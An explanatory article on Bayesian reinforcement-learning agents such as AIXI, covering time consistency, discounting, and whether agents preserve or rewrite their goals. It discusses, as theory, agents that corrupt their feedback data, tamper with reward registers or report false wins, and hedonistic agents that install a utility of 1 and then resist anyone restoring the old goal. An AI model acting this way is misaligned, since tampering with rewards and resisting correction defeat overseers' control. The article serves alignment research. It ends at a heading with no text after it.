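# Time consistency, goal preservation and reward corruption in Bayesian reinforcement-learning agents

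## What a Bayesian reinforcement-learning agent is

In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program learns how to act by trying things out and receiving numerical rewards. The program is called the agent, and whatever it interacts with is called its environment. A Bayesian reinforcement-learning agent is an idealised agent that starts with a probability for each environment it might be in, revises those probabilities as evidence comes in, and always takes the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody can run such an agent in full, but its definition is precise enough to prove theorems about, and theorists use it to work out how very capable agents would behave.

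An agent may have to learn its goal from people while it is already acting. Such an agent could make plans and then drop them as its understanding of the goal changes. It could also let something overwrite its goal, or interfere with the people who teach it and so end up with a goal that is easier to satisfy. Researchers have asked whether an agent that reasons well would do any of this.

Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, describe an integrated Bayesian agent that uses a single set of probabilities both to learn what people want and to plan what to do. They conclude that the agent is "time-consistent, utility-preserving, and with no direct incentive to corrupt the data" it learns from, provided that it takes its own future learning into account when it plans.

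The 2018 report, dated 22 June, is visibly a draft in places, with sentences that break off halfway. A note on its title page refers readers to a 2019 paper that supersedes it. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues revised that paper, *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, in 2021, and the revision contains a weaker version of the claim. Under three assumptions about the feedback data, an agent of this kind can have only one reason to influence the data, which is to make them more informative about what people want. Such an agent could still behave in unwelcome ways (the paper mentions one that forcefully interrogates its user), and the weaker claim relies more on assumptions that may fail.

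### Histories, policies and discounting

At each discrete time step, the agent takes an action and receives an observation, sometimes with a reward or feedback from a user. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) gives a motor movement and a keystroke as examples of actions, and a camera image as an example of an observation. The history is the sequence of actions and observations, with any rewards or feedback, up to a given time. If *a* stands for an action and *e* for everything the agent receives in response, a history of two steps is a₁e₁a₂e₂.

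A policy is a rule that assigns a next action, or a probability for each possible next action, to every history that could occur, so it covers situations the agent will never meet. For example, the policy of a robot that is about to ask a question already specifies what the robot will do after each possible answer. This is why "plan" and "policy" are nearly synonyms in this literature.

Most textbook reinforcement learning assumes that the current state of the world contains everything relevant to what happens next. History-based agents don't rely on this assumption. In the 2018 report, the world has an underlying state, but the agent never sees it directly and has to infer what it can from its history.

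Later rewards usually count for less. The standard method is to multiply a reward by a discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1, once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent of an immediate one. Discounting keeps the sum of an endless stream of rewards finite. It also gives the agent an effective horizon, which *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) defines as the number of steps after which the remaining rewards carry less than some chosen fraction of the total weight. For γ = 0.9 and a fraction of one per cent, the horizon is 44 steps.

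### Learning as a reweighting of environments

An environment, in this theory, is a complete probabilistic rule: given the history and the next action, it fixes the probability of each thing the agent might observe. The agent does not know which rule is the true one. It has a class of candidates, and each candidate ν has a prior weight w(ν), the probability the agent assigns to it before seeing anything. Averaging the candidates by their weights produces one overall forecast, the mixture ξ:

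ξ(observations, given actions) = Σ w(ν) · ν(observations, given actions), summed over all candidates ν.

This mixture is the agent's belief distribution. The agent learns by applying Bayes' rule to it. After each observation, the agent multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability that candidate assigned to the observation, then rescales the weights so they add up to one.

Suppose there are just two candidates, and the agent gives them equal weight. A lever pays out with probability 0.9 in the first and 0.3 in the second, so the mixture puts the chance of a payout at 0.6. If the lever pays out, the weights move from 0.5 each to 0.75 for the first and 0.25 for the second, and the forecast for the next pull rises to 0.75. A Bayesian agent learns only by this kind of reweighting.

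To act, the agent needs a way of scoring outcomes. A utility function *u* assigns a number to every complete history, and the value of a policy π is the average of that number over all the ways the future might go, weighted by ξ:

V(π) = expected value under ξ of *u*, given the history so far and given that the agent follows π.

The agent chooses a policy with the highest value, which is an average under ξ, not under the true environment. The agent's incentives therefore depend on its own forecast, and a bad forecast will produce odd incentives. Everitt and Hutter do not require the true environment to be among the candidates.

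They also concede that practical agents are rarely perfectly Bayesian. They defend the idealisation by arguing that an intelligent agent has reason to move closer to it, so more capable systems may come to resemble it. They loosely compare neural networks, whose possible parameter settings resemble a class of candidate environments, with some settings favoured over others, but warn against reading too much into the comparison.

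### AIXI

The best-known agent of this kind is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains that the name joins the letters AI to the Greek letter ξ. AIXI differs from other agents of this kind in the size of its candidate class, which includes every environment that a computer program could generate. It favours simple explanations without excluding complicated ones, because each additional bit in a program's length halves its prior weight. A program ten bits shorter than another therefore starts with 1,024 times the weight.

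Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole agent, called AIXI, as a one-line formula. The formula considers every program that would have produced the history so far, and gives shorter programs more weight. It uses these programs to forecast what each possible sequence of future actions would bring, and adds up the rewards. It then works backwards from the end of the agent's life, averaging over the environment's possible responses and picking the best action at each of the agent's turns, much as a chess program searches a tree of moves. No machine can finish this computation. AIXI is only "limit-computable", which means that a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right action, but there is no general way to tell when it has settled. Hutter reports that one approximation of AIXI learned noughts and crosses, a simplified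 poker and Pacman without being told the rules.

Kim and Lee define AIXI as the best policy for the mixture ξ, which makes it the best on average under its own prior. Also, no other agent can do better in one environment without doing worse in another. Neither result guarantees success in any particular world. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* remarks that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, since a system that starts out with knowledge of roads would drive better. The choice of prior can also do lasting damage. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) calls AIXI a theoretical gold standard for a single agent, but cites the "dogmatic prior", under which the agent is almost certain that any departure from some arbitrary policy will bring zero reward forever. An agent with that prior may never try anything else, and so never find out that it was mistaken.

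Researchers still use universal AI, the theory around AIXI, as a reference point. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) places it at the far end of the continuum of machine intelligence.

AIXI is model-based, meaning that it plans with an explicit model of its environment. Many practical systems are model-free and learn directly how much reward to expect from each action. Until recently, every agent proved optimal in this general setting was model-based. Kim and Lee introduced the first model-free one. The difference matters for goals as well as efficiency. A model-based agent can predict a future and then evaluate it by whatever standard its designers choose, but Everitt and Hutter saw no way to separate prediction from evaluation in a model-free agent.

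### Reward signal, reward function and utility function

People often use "reward" informally for several different things, and confusing them quickly leads to mistakes in arguments about corrupted goals. For example, a chess program might receive +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other step. The reward signal is the stream of numbers that reaches the program. The reward function is the rule that determines each number from the state of the board. The utility function is what the program maximises in expectation, and it scores whole histories rather than single steps. A memory fault that turned a −1 into a +1 would change the reward signal but not the reward function.

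The reward function that someone implements can also differ from the one they intended. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds there, but the implemented function initially rewards the agent for rocks.

A designer can build a utility function from either the signal or the function:

- from the signal: *u* = Σ γᵏ · rₖ, where rₖ is the number the agent receives at step k;
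- from the function: *u* = Σ γᵏ · R(history up to step k), where R is the reward function the agent holds at the moment of planning.

The two sums agree unless something changes the signal or the function along the way. The second version is called current-reward-function optimisation, or simulation optimisation in the 2018 report, because the agent simulates a future and judges it by the function it holds now.

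Standard AIXI maximises a reward signal. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends it to a much wider class of utility functions over histories, partly because a designer concerned with alignment may want to specify the goal directly. The paper contrasts this approach with Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis", which holds that all goals amount to maximising the expected sum of a received number. Some of the programs AIXI considers as possible environments stop producing output, so a utility function over complete histories needs a rule for histories that break off, a problem that sums of rewards often hide. The rule can treat the break as the agent's death and assign it a value, or treat it as ignorance about what comes next.

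The 2018 claim concerns a more complex case, in which the agent has to learn the reward function as it goes. People supply feedback data, such as answers, corrections or demonstrations, and a reward predictor uses the data to estimate which reward function they intend. In the scheme that Leike and colleagues propose, the user trains a reward model and a separate agent learns to maximise its output. This report calls such a system a modular agent. The integrated Bayesian agent has no separate reward model. Each candidate environment comes with a candidate reward function, and the agent estimates the intended reward by averaging over those functions with the same ξ that it uses to forecast everything else. The proof that this removes the direct incentive to corrupt data depends on the agent using the same ξ for both tasks.

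### Causal diagrams and the do-operator

Whether an agent has an incentive to change something is a causal question, because it depends on whether the change would bring the agent more of what it maximises. Both papers answer such questions with causal diagrams, in which nodes stand for quantities and an arrow from one node to another means that the first directly influences the second. Everitt and Hutter explain the idea with a burglar alarm that can be set off by a burglar or a small earthquake and that prompts a call from the security company. Someone who hears the alarm should think a burglary more likely, but someone who switches it on by hand learns nothing about burglars, though the company will still call. The do-operator marks this difference. Conditioning on "alarm = on" updates beliefs about both causes and effects, while conditioning on do(alarm = on) cuts the arrows into the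 alarm and updates only beliefs about what lies downstream. The value of a policy uses the second kind of conditioning, V(π) = E[*u* | history, do(π)], because the agent sets its policy rather than merely observing it.

The 2021 paper adds nodes to the diagram for the agent's decisions and the rewards it maximises, and uses them to derive a test for incentives. An agent can have an incentive to influence a quantity only if a chain of arrows runs from one of its decisions through that quantity to a reward. Such a chain does not prove that the incentive exists, because an arrow means only that an influence is possible.

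### A robot that can make tea or coffee

The same small example, invented for this reference, illustrates all the agent designs that follow. A household robot is about to make its owner one drink, but it does not know which drink the owner wants.

| What the owner wants | Probability | Value of making tea | Value of making coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| Coffee | 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 |

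Before making the drink, the robot can ask and receive a true answer, block the answer, or forge it so that the incoming message reads "tea" whatever the owner wants.

In the terms above, the rows of the table are two candidate reward functions, the probabilities are the robot's belief distribution over them, and the answer is feedback data. The unequal values are chosen so that the less likely wish is more rewarding to fulfil. The example does not yet specify how the robot would interpret an answer it has forged, because agent designs differ on that point.

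The true expected value of an action is measured by what the owner really wants. If the robot asks and gets a true answer, it always makes the right drink, so asking is worth 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. If it blocks the answer, it has to choose without knowing which drink the owner wants. Tea is then worth 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 and coffee 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so blocking is worth at most 0.4.

Time consistency means that a plan that is optimal now is still optimal, by the agent's later standard, at every later point the plan reaches. Utility preservation is an agent's incentive to keep its future selves pursuing its present utility function. An agent has no direct data corruption incentive if altering the feedback data does not in itself raise its expected value, though it may still prefer, for some other reason, a policy that alters the data.

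## Time consistency: when the agent keeps to its plan

An agent can respond to news and still keep to its plan. If the robot plans to make whichever drink the owner names, it follows that plan when it hears "tea" and makes tea. It would be inconsistent if, after hearing "tea", it compared its options again and preferred to make coffee.

Let V(π | h) be the value of policy π to an agent whose history so far is h, and let π* be a policy with the highest value at h. The agent is time-consistent if π* still has the highest value at every longer history h′ that π* reaches from h with positive probability. The agent computes values at h′ with the utility function and beliefs it has by then. The definition leaves out histories with probability zero because what π* prescribes there doesn't affect its value at h. It also allows ties, so another policy may be equally good at h′.

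### Why one goal and one prior are enough

An agent is time-consistent if it has a single utility function over complete histories and a single prior, and learns by Bayes' rule. The proof starts from the fact that today's value is a weighted average of tomorrow's values:

V(π | h) = Σ P(h′ | h, π) · V(π | h′), summed over all histories h′ one step longer than h.

Here P(h′ | h, π) is the probability, under the agent's belief distribution ξ, that following π leads from h to h′. The robot's value of 0.6 for asking is such an average over the two answers it might hear. The same formula holds when h′ is longer than h by two steps, or by any other fixed number of steps.

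Suppose π* is optimal at h, but another policy ρ does better at some reachable history h′. Let p be the probability of reaching h′ and δ the size of the improvement, both greater than zero. We can define a new policy that copies ρ at h′ and its continuations, and copies π* everywhere else. The new policy reaches h′ with the same probability p, because it is identical to π* up to that point, and it matches π* at every other history of the same length. Its value at h is therefore V(π* | h) + pδ. This contradicts the optimality of π*, so no such ρ exists.

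For example, a plan to ask and then make coffee whatever the answer is worth 0.4. On hearing "tea", the robot could switch drinks and raise the value from 0 to 1. Since it hears "tea" with probability 0.2, including this switch in the plan from the start would have raised the plan's initial value by 0.2, so the original plan was not optimal.

The argument uses five premises:

- The agent has the same utility function at h and at h′.
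- Its beliefs at h′ are its beliefs at h, conditioned by Bayes' rule on what has happened since.
- The probabilities of the possible next histories add up to one.
- The agent could have planned at h any continuation open to it at h′, and planning it would not have changed the chance of reaching h′. (This can fail if something in the environment predicts the agent's policy and reacts in advance.)
- An optimal policy exists. Wyeth and Hutter give an example in which none does: an undiscounted agent can collect a single reward of 1 − 1/t by acting at step t, so waiting one more step improves every plan to act.

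The proof does not require the agent's beliefs to be accurate, so even an agent whose dogmatic prior leads it to follow an arbitrary policy is time-consistent.

### Discounting

A discount rule that measures delay from the present can break the first premise, because the agent weighs the same future rewards differently as it gets older. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, worked out which rules are safe. They write d(k, t) for the weight that an agent of age k puts on a reward at time t, and they call a set of weights time-consistent if the agent keeps to its plans in every environment. They proved that this happens exactly when, for each age k, there is a positive number α(k) such that

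d(k, t) = α(k) · d(1, t) for all t ≥ k.

For the agent to keep to its plan, its weights at a later age must be proportional to its original weights on the times that remain. Proportional weights are sufficient because multiplying every value by the same positive number leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. They are also necessary because, if the relative weight of two future times changes as the agent ages, some environment offers a choice between a reward at the first time and a larger one at the second, with sizes chosen so that the agent prefers one when young and the other when older.

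Two agents each choose between a reward of 2 on day 10 and a reward of 3 on day 12. One weights each reward by 1/(1 + delay), a form of hyperbolic discounting, and the other multiplies it by 0.9 for each day of delay.

| Day on which the agent compares | Hyperbolic: 2 on day 10 | Hyperbolic: 3 on day 12 | 0.9 per day: 2 on day 10 | 0.9 per day: 3 on day 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
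| 7 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.46 | 1.77 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.43 |

The hyperbolic agent plans to wait, becomes indifferent on day 7 and takes the smaller reward on day 10. For the other agent, waiting is always worth 1.215 times as much as not waiting. Lattimore and Hutter cite evidence of similar reversals in people. Many prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days but, a month later, would rather have $100 today than $110 tomorrow.

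They also report the economist Robert Strotz's 1955 result that geometric discounting is the only consistent rule among those that depend only on delay. This follows quickly from their theorem. When the agent ages by one step, every future reward comes one step nearer. Consistency requires every weight to change by the same factor, so each extra step of delay must multiply the weight by the same fraction.

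Discount rules other than geometric discounting can also be time-consistent if the weights can depend on the date. A designer can choose any list of weights for the agent's whole life and keep it fixed. With weights of 1/t², counted from the agent's first step, a reward at step 12 always counts for 100/144 as much as one at step 10. This agent also becomes more far-sighted as it ages, because at age k roughly half of the remaining weight lies within the next k steps. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) recommends a consistent rule with a growing horizon as "an effective means of agent discounting". Kim and Lee use one fixed sequence of weights and rescale it at each step. They extend their results for model-free agents to consistent sequences that decay faster than a geometric one.

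### Moving horizons and agents that expect to change their minds

Many programs look a fixed number of steps ahead, as a chess program does when it searches to a set depth. If the agent cares equally about the next H steps and not at all about later ones, its horizon moves forward as it ages, so its weights do not satisfy the theorem's condition. They do satisfy it if the agent has a fixed lifetime and cares equally about every step up to the final date.

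Lattimore and Hutter give an example in which an agent with a moving horizon never collects a reward. The agent can stop at any step and collect a single reward, which is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. An agent that looks two steps ahead prefers 2/3 at the next step to 1/2 now. One step later it prefers 3/4 to 2/3, and it goes on postponing forever. An agent that discounts by 0.9 per step plans from the start to collect 3/4 at the third step, and does so.

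*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) calls time inconsistency "an artifact of bad planning", because the agent wrongly predicts its own later actions. The postponing agent never stops, though at each step it chooses as if it will stop at the next one.

In practice, the damage may be small. Lattimore and Hutter observe that serious inconsistency seems rare in game-playing programs with a moving horizon, presumably because few games reward endless postponement. They also put a limit on the loss. Let D(j, k) be the total difference between the weights at ages j and k, summed over the times still ahead of both. Measured by the agent's original weights, the cost of its later changes of plan is at most

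ε + D(1, t) + D(1, 2) + D(2, 3) + … + D(t − 1, t),

where t is the first step at which the original plan has no more than ε of expected value left to collect. Rounding errors in a geometric rule therefore do little harm, and neither does cutting off the search at a great enough depth. But the differences add up over time, and Lattimore and Hutter construct cases in which the loss comes close to this limit.

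An agent that knows how its weights will change can plan around its later choices. Lattimore and Hutter treat it as a series of players, one for each time step, and look for a policy that no player would want to depart from when its turn comes. Game theorists call such a policy a subgame-perfect equilibrium. In one of their examples, the agent can take a reward of 4 immediately or continue. If it continues, it receives 1 and then chooses either 3 at the second step or 1 at the second step and 3 at the third. Its initial weights on the three steps are 2, 1 and 2, but when it reaches the second step, its weights on the second and third steps are 3 and 1.

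Taking the 4 is worth 8 by the original weights, and continuing to the slower option is worth 9, so a naive agent continues. But at the second step, the slower option is worth only 6 and the immediate 3 is worth 9, so the agent takes the 3 and gets a total worth 5 by its original weights. An agent that foresees this takes the 4 at the start.

Lattimore and Hutter prove that at least one equilibrium policy always exists under their assumptions, but there may be several with different values. The postponing agent has exactly two such policies. It can stop at odd-numbered steps, which earns 1/2 at once, or at even-numbered steps, which earns 2/3 at the second step. Both are better than postponing forever, but neither reaches the 3/4 that the geometric agent collects. Lattimore and Hutter see this ambiguity as a further reason to use consistent weights.

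An inconsistent agent that foresees its later choices also has a reason to restrict them. On day 0, the hyperbolic agent in the table would accept a guaranteed 2.4 on day 12 in place of a free choice on day 10, because it knows that it would otherwise take the 2. A similar conflict between earlier and later preferences can arise in an agent that judges plans by its current estimate of the reward function and revises that estimate as it learns.

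### Beliefs that do not follow Bayes' rule

An agent can keep its utility function and still abandon its plans if it misjudges evidence. Suppose the robot cannot ask, but may see the owner take out a cup with a saucer. The owner does this with probability 0.6 when they want tea and 0.4 when they want coffee. Seeing the saucer therefore raises the probability of tea from 0.2 to about 0.27 by Bayes' rule. Making tea is better only if this probability is above one third, so the best plan is to make coffee whether or not the saucer appears. This plan has an expected utility of 0.4.

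If the robot overreacts by counting the saucer as two independent pieces of evidence, it arrives at 0.36 and makes tea. Judged by its original beliefs, this behaviour is worth 0.36, which is 0.04 less than keeping to its plan.

Economists call the same property dynamic consistency, and they have studied whether an agent with this property must be Bayesian. They usually start from Leonard Savage's axioms for choice under uncertainty. One of these, the sure-thing principle, requires that if two options have the same result when some event occurs, the choice between them depends only on their results when it does not. Epstein and Le Breton (1993), in *Dynamically Consistent Beliefs must be Bayesian*, replaced only this axiom with dynamic consistency and found that the agent must still update by Bayes' rule. Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, similarly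 use time consistency as one of the requirements from which they derive the prediction method behind AIXI.

These results do not settle whether an agent should have a single probability for each event. One alternative is to hold a set of priors and choose the option with the highest worst-case expected reward. An agent that does this can reverse its choice even if it updates every prior correctly. Suppose the owner wants tea with probability 1/3, and otherwise either wants coffee or has no preference, in unknown proportions. The robot earns 1 for any acceptable drink. Coffee is acceptable with probability exactly 2/3, while the probability for tea could be as low as 1/3, so the robot plans to make coffee. Before it starts, it learns that the owner does have a preference. The probability that the owner wants tea now lies between 1/3 and 1, and the probability for coffee lies between 0 and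 2/3. Tea now has the better worst case, so the robot switches to tea, although it would have made coffee if it had committed to its plan before learning this.

The robot could avoid this reversal by ranking two options only when all its priors agree. *Dynamic objective and subjective rationality* (2019) describes the link between dynamic consistency and updating each prior separately, for such preferences, as "a kind of 'folk theorem'" that economists knew by the early 1990s. However, the robot could then no longer rank tea against coffee, either before or after the news.

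*Non-Bayesian updating* models an agent that relies too heavily on its prior beliefs or on new data. The agent can anticipate these departures from Bayes' rule and plans accordingly, but it cannot stop them. It resembles Lattimore and Hutter's equilibrium planner, with changing beliefs in place of changing weights.

None of this undermines the proof for a Bayesian agent. But the economic results weaken the argument that a capable agent must be Bayesian, because that argument assumes the agent values dynamic consistency or accepts axioms that not everyone shares.

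### Missing probability in AIXI

AIXI does not satisfy the third premise. Some of its candidate programs stop producing output, and no algorithm can identify all of them in advance, so the probabilities that ξ assigns to the next observation can add up to less than one. Mathematicians call such a distribution a semimeasure.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, compare two definitions of value that agree for ordinary probabilities but differ when a history can break off. The older, iterative definition adds up the rewards to a given step, weights each total by the probability of the entire history to that step, and takes the limit as the step goes to infinity. Rewards in a history that breaks off therefore don't count, and in this sense the definition "conditions on surviving forever". The recursive definition counts each reward when it arrives and then adds the value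 of what follows, weighted by its probability.

Leike and Hutter illustrate the difference with a choice between two actions. The first gives a reward of 1, and then the environment ends. The second gives a tiny reward ε, and the environment continues forever with no further reward. The recursive agent chooses the first action, but the iterative agent values it at zero and chooses the second.

Leike and Hutter introduced the recursive definition mainly to make AIXI easier to compute. They found that AIXI is not limit-computable by default, contrary to Hutter's earlier description. It becomes limit-computable if it uses the recursive value and accepts actions within a small margin of the best.

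They do not discuss time consistency, but under their iterative definition of value an agent can change its plan. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 at the first step whatever it does. At the second step it can play safe, which gives no reward and no chance that the environment ends, or take a reward of 0.5 followed by a 40 per cent chance that the environment ends. Ignoring discounting between the two steps, the iterative value of the safe plan is initially 1 and that of the risky plan is 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9. At the second step, the iterative definition counts only the rewards from then on. The safe plan now has a value of 0 and the risky plan has a value of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the agent switches to the risky plan.

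The first reward caused the reversal, because it initially counted only if the agent survived and later was no longer part of the calculation. The recursive value favours the risky option at both steps. The recursive value is also consistent in general, because the proof still holds when the weights on later values are non-negative and sum to less than one.

Wyeth and Hutter instead interpret the missing probability as ignorance rather than death. The agent considers every way of assigning that probability to possible continuations and evaluates a policy by the worst assignment. If rewards cannot be negative and zero is a possible reward, the worst continuation gives zero reward forever. This has the same value as death, so the recursive definition is a special case of this approach.

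The two interpretations can lead to different choices even when every reward is positive. In an environment that Wyeth and Hutter describe, a safe action always gives a reward of 1. A risky action gives 2, but each time the agent takes it, there is an even chance that the environment ends before the reward arrives. The weights on successive steps are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If the agent interprets the end as death, always taking the safe action is worth 1 and always taking the risky one is worth 2/3. If it interprets the end as ignorance, it assumes that it will receive at least the minimum reward of 1 at every later step, so always taking the risky action is worth 4/3.

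Worst-case reasoning made the robot drop its plan to make coffee, but a result by Wyeth and Hutter rules out the same problem here for non-negative utilities, though they make no claim about this themselves. They show that the worst-case value equals an ordinary expected utility if each broken-off history is given the utility of its worst continuation. The probabilities of finished and broken-off histories together add up to one. An agent that keeps these utilities and conditions on its history therefore meets the premises of the original proof, provided an optimal policy exists. Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst, and they suggest looking for a principled way to redistribute the missing probability.

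## Utility preservation: whether the agent would rewrite its own goal

The proof of time consistency assumes that the agent's utility function never changes. An agent that can access its own program, or damage the machine that runs it, may be able to change that function. Whether it would want to do so depends on how it evaluates a future in which it has a different goal.

### Omohundro's argument

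Omohundro (2008) argues in *The basic AI drives* that almost every sufficiently advanced system will protect its utility function from modification. An agent whose goal changes will usually act in ways that serve the old goal less well. Omohundro (2009) imagines in *AGI-08 Talk* a book-loving agent that adopts the goal of burning books at a malicious arsonist's suggestion. The altered agent would destroy what the original agent valued, so the original agent has a strong reason to prevent the change.

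Omohundro allows for some unusual cases in which an agent might change its own utility function. If an agent's utility is the total time that its stored utility function is zero, it could do best by overwriting that function with zero. An agent short of memory might delete parts of its utility function that it never expects to use. In a conflict, an agent might give itself a desire for revenge and reveal this to its opponent, because a credible threat of retaliation can deter an attack.

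The wording of the goal also matters. Omohundro describes a chess robot that records its wins in an internal register. If its utility is the number in the register, the robot can increase its utility by changing that number instead of playing. This doesn't work if its utility depends on the games it actually wins.

### Early formal versions

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical agent that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. It applies the same test to changes to its utility function, using the utility function it already has. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring (2011) modelled agents that choose their next program together with their next action and rank the programs by expected value.

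Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proved a version of Omohundro's claim for an agent of this type. After each history h, a policy π selects an action a and the policy π′ that the agent will use next. The value of π is

v(π, h) = u(h) + γ · Σ P(o | h, a) · v(π′, hao), summed over all observations o.

The agent, π\*, always selects the action and next policy that together have the highest value. Hibbard's Proposition 4 states that π\* always selects itself as the next policy. The proposition assumes that the discount factor is constant, that the environment can neither read nor alter the agent's program, and that the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement.

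To see why this holds, suppose that π\* selected a different policy. That policy would have to be strictly better than π\*, and therefore strictly better after at least one possible observation. But π\* already selects the best available pair after that observation, so no other policy can do better there.

Hibbard points out that the agent can still improve its predictions by updating on its history, without installing a new belief distribution.

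This result depends largely on the rule about strict improvement. Without that rule, the agent might be indifferent between keeping its policy and replacing it, and the proposition would not determine which it does.

### Three ways to value a changed self

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, dropped this rule and let the agent modify itself. In their model, every action has two parts. One affects the world, and the other installs the policy the agent will use at the next step. In a second version, the agent installs a utility function instead, and then follows a policy that is optimal for it. The agent can make any change at any time. This exaggerates what a real agent could do, but an agent that leaves its goal alone under these conditions would also do so with fewer opportunities.

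Ordinary learning does not count as self-modification in this model, because a single policy already covers everything the agent might learn.

The paper compares three ways of valuing an action. Let h′ be the history one step after h, and let V(π, h) be the value of the action that π selects at h. The value Q(h, a) of an action is then:

- for a hedonistic agent, E[u_next(h′) + γ · V(π, h′)];
- for an ignorant agent, E[u_now(h′) + γ · V(π, h′)];
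- for a realistic agent, E[u_now(h′) + γ · V(π_next, h′)].

Here u_next and π_next are the utility function and policy that the action installs, and π is the policy under evaluation. The ignorant and realistic agents judge every step of a plan by u_now, the utility function they have when they make the plan. The hedonistic agent judges each step by the utility function it will have at that point.

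For example, suppose the household robot will ask its owner and get a true answer, but can first rewrite its utility function so that every outcome is worth 1. After the rewrite, it would have no reason to prefer either drink, and we can assume it would always make coffee.

| Agent | Judges the future by | Predicts its later actions from | Value of keeping the goal | Value of rewriting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
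| Hedonistic | Its later utility function | Its present or later policy, with the same result | 0.6 | 1 |
| Ignorant | Its present utility function | Its present policy | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Realistic | Its present utility function | Its later policy | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The hedonistic robot rewrites its goal, the ignorant robot is indifferent to rewriting it, and the realistic robot keeps it. The true expected value of rewriting is 0.4 in every case, because the owner gets coffee whatever the answer is.

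### The 2016 theorems

Theorem 14 shows that a hedonistic agent can act optimally by replacing its own goal. Utilities in the model lie between 0 and 1, so the highest possible value is 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ). The agent can reach this value by installing a utility function that always returns 1, whatever else it does. This policy is optimal even if the agent's later behaviour is useless by the original standard. In the worst case, the agent would care only about surviving to enjoy its new utility, and might be hard to stop.

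Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that plays chess through a text interface. It submits moves and receives a description of the board and a reward between 0 and 1. A bug in the interface also lets it submit a command that sets its utility function to 1. A hedonistic agent would use the command, and would then only need to prevent anyone from restoring the old function.

Theorem 15 shows that an ignorant agent is indifferent to self-modification. Suppose two policies take the same actions in the world, but one installs a different successor at some step. The ignorant agent assumes that its present policy will keep choosing its actions, so it predicts the same future for both. It judges both futures by the same utility function, so they have the same value. The agent therefore does not seek to change its goal, but it does not guard against changing it by accident either.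 The paper's example is a Mars rover that damages its own computer by driving into a rock.

Theorem 16 shows that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later installs will also choose actions that are optimal under its original utility function.

The proof works forward one step at a time. The first policy is optimal by assumption. Suppose the policy in use at a later step is also optimal but installs a successor that would choose a worse action after some observation. The agent could have installed the first policy instead, which would have been at least as good after every observation and strictly better after that one. The model gives every observation a positive probability, so the policy that installed the worse successor was not optimal, which is a contradiction. The proof of time consistency uses the same kind of substitution.

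A realistic chess agent would therefore ignore the command that sets its utility to 1, because its later self would no longer try to win. The theorem does not rule out the agent altering the chess program to report false wins, which would change the input to its utility function but not the function itself.

Theorem 16 is stronger than Hibbard's result because it covers every optimal policy, however the agent chooses between equally good options. Hibbard showed only that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself. This is also true of ignorant agents, which would keep their goals if they changed them only when doing so was strictly better. His result therefore can't be used to distinguish an agent that protects its goal from one that is indifferent to changing it.

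The agent in Theorem 16 may still modify itself in harmless ways, such as installing a faster program that makes the same choices. It may also install a policy that behaves badly after histories that can no longer occur. For example, once the robot has asked its question, it could adopt absurd instructions for the case where it had blocked the answer instead. The theorem therefore guarantees good choices only along the path the agent actually takes.

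### What modification-independence rules out

The theorem requires the agent's beliefs and utility function to be modification-independent, meaning that they may depend on the agent's actions in the world and its observations, but not on the changes it has made to itself. The utility function therefore can't reward or punish self-modification directly, and the environment can't respond to a change in the agent's program until that change affects its actions.

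Omohundro's exceptions all violate this assumption. An agent that wants its stored utility function to equal zero cares directly about its own program. Deleting part of the function to save memory affects what the agent can do later. A desire for revenge deters an opponent only if the opponent can learn of it before the agent acts.

The assumption is more realistic for an isolated program than for one whose code other people can inspect. But under this assumption, designers do not need to add a penalty for self-modification. Such a penalty would have to distinguish dangerous changes from useful ones, which could be difficult.

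### Self-corruption awareness

In their 2018 report, Everitt and Hutter call the realistic agent self-corruption aware. The ignorant agent matches what they call self-corruption unaware. They express the difference with the do-operator:

- aware: V(π) = E[*u* | history, do(πₜ = π)];
- unaware: V(π) = E[*u* | history, do(πₜ = πₜ₊₁ = … = π)].

The aware agent chooses only its current policy, and predicts how its actions might change that policy later. The unaware agent calculates as if it could fix its policy forever. The 2021 paper calls the two agents "TI-considering" and "TI-ignoring", where TI stands for time inconsistency.

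Hedonistic agents are distinguished by the standard they use to judge the future, so they do not correspond to either type. Awareness concerns only how an agent predicts its own later actions, so it does not always protect a reward function. An aware agent whose goal is to maximise the sum of the rewards it receives will protect that goal, but it has no reason to preserve the rule that generates the rewards, since a corrupted rule could produce higher rewards. To protect its reward function, an agent needs both awareness and current-reward-function optimisation.

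### Rocks and diamonds

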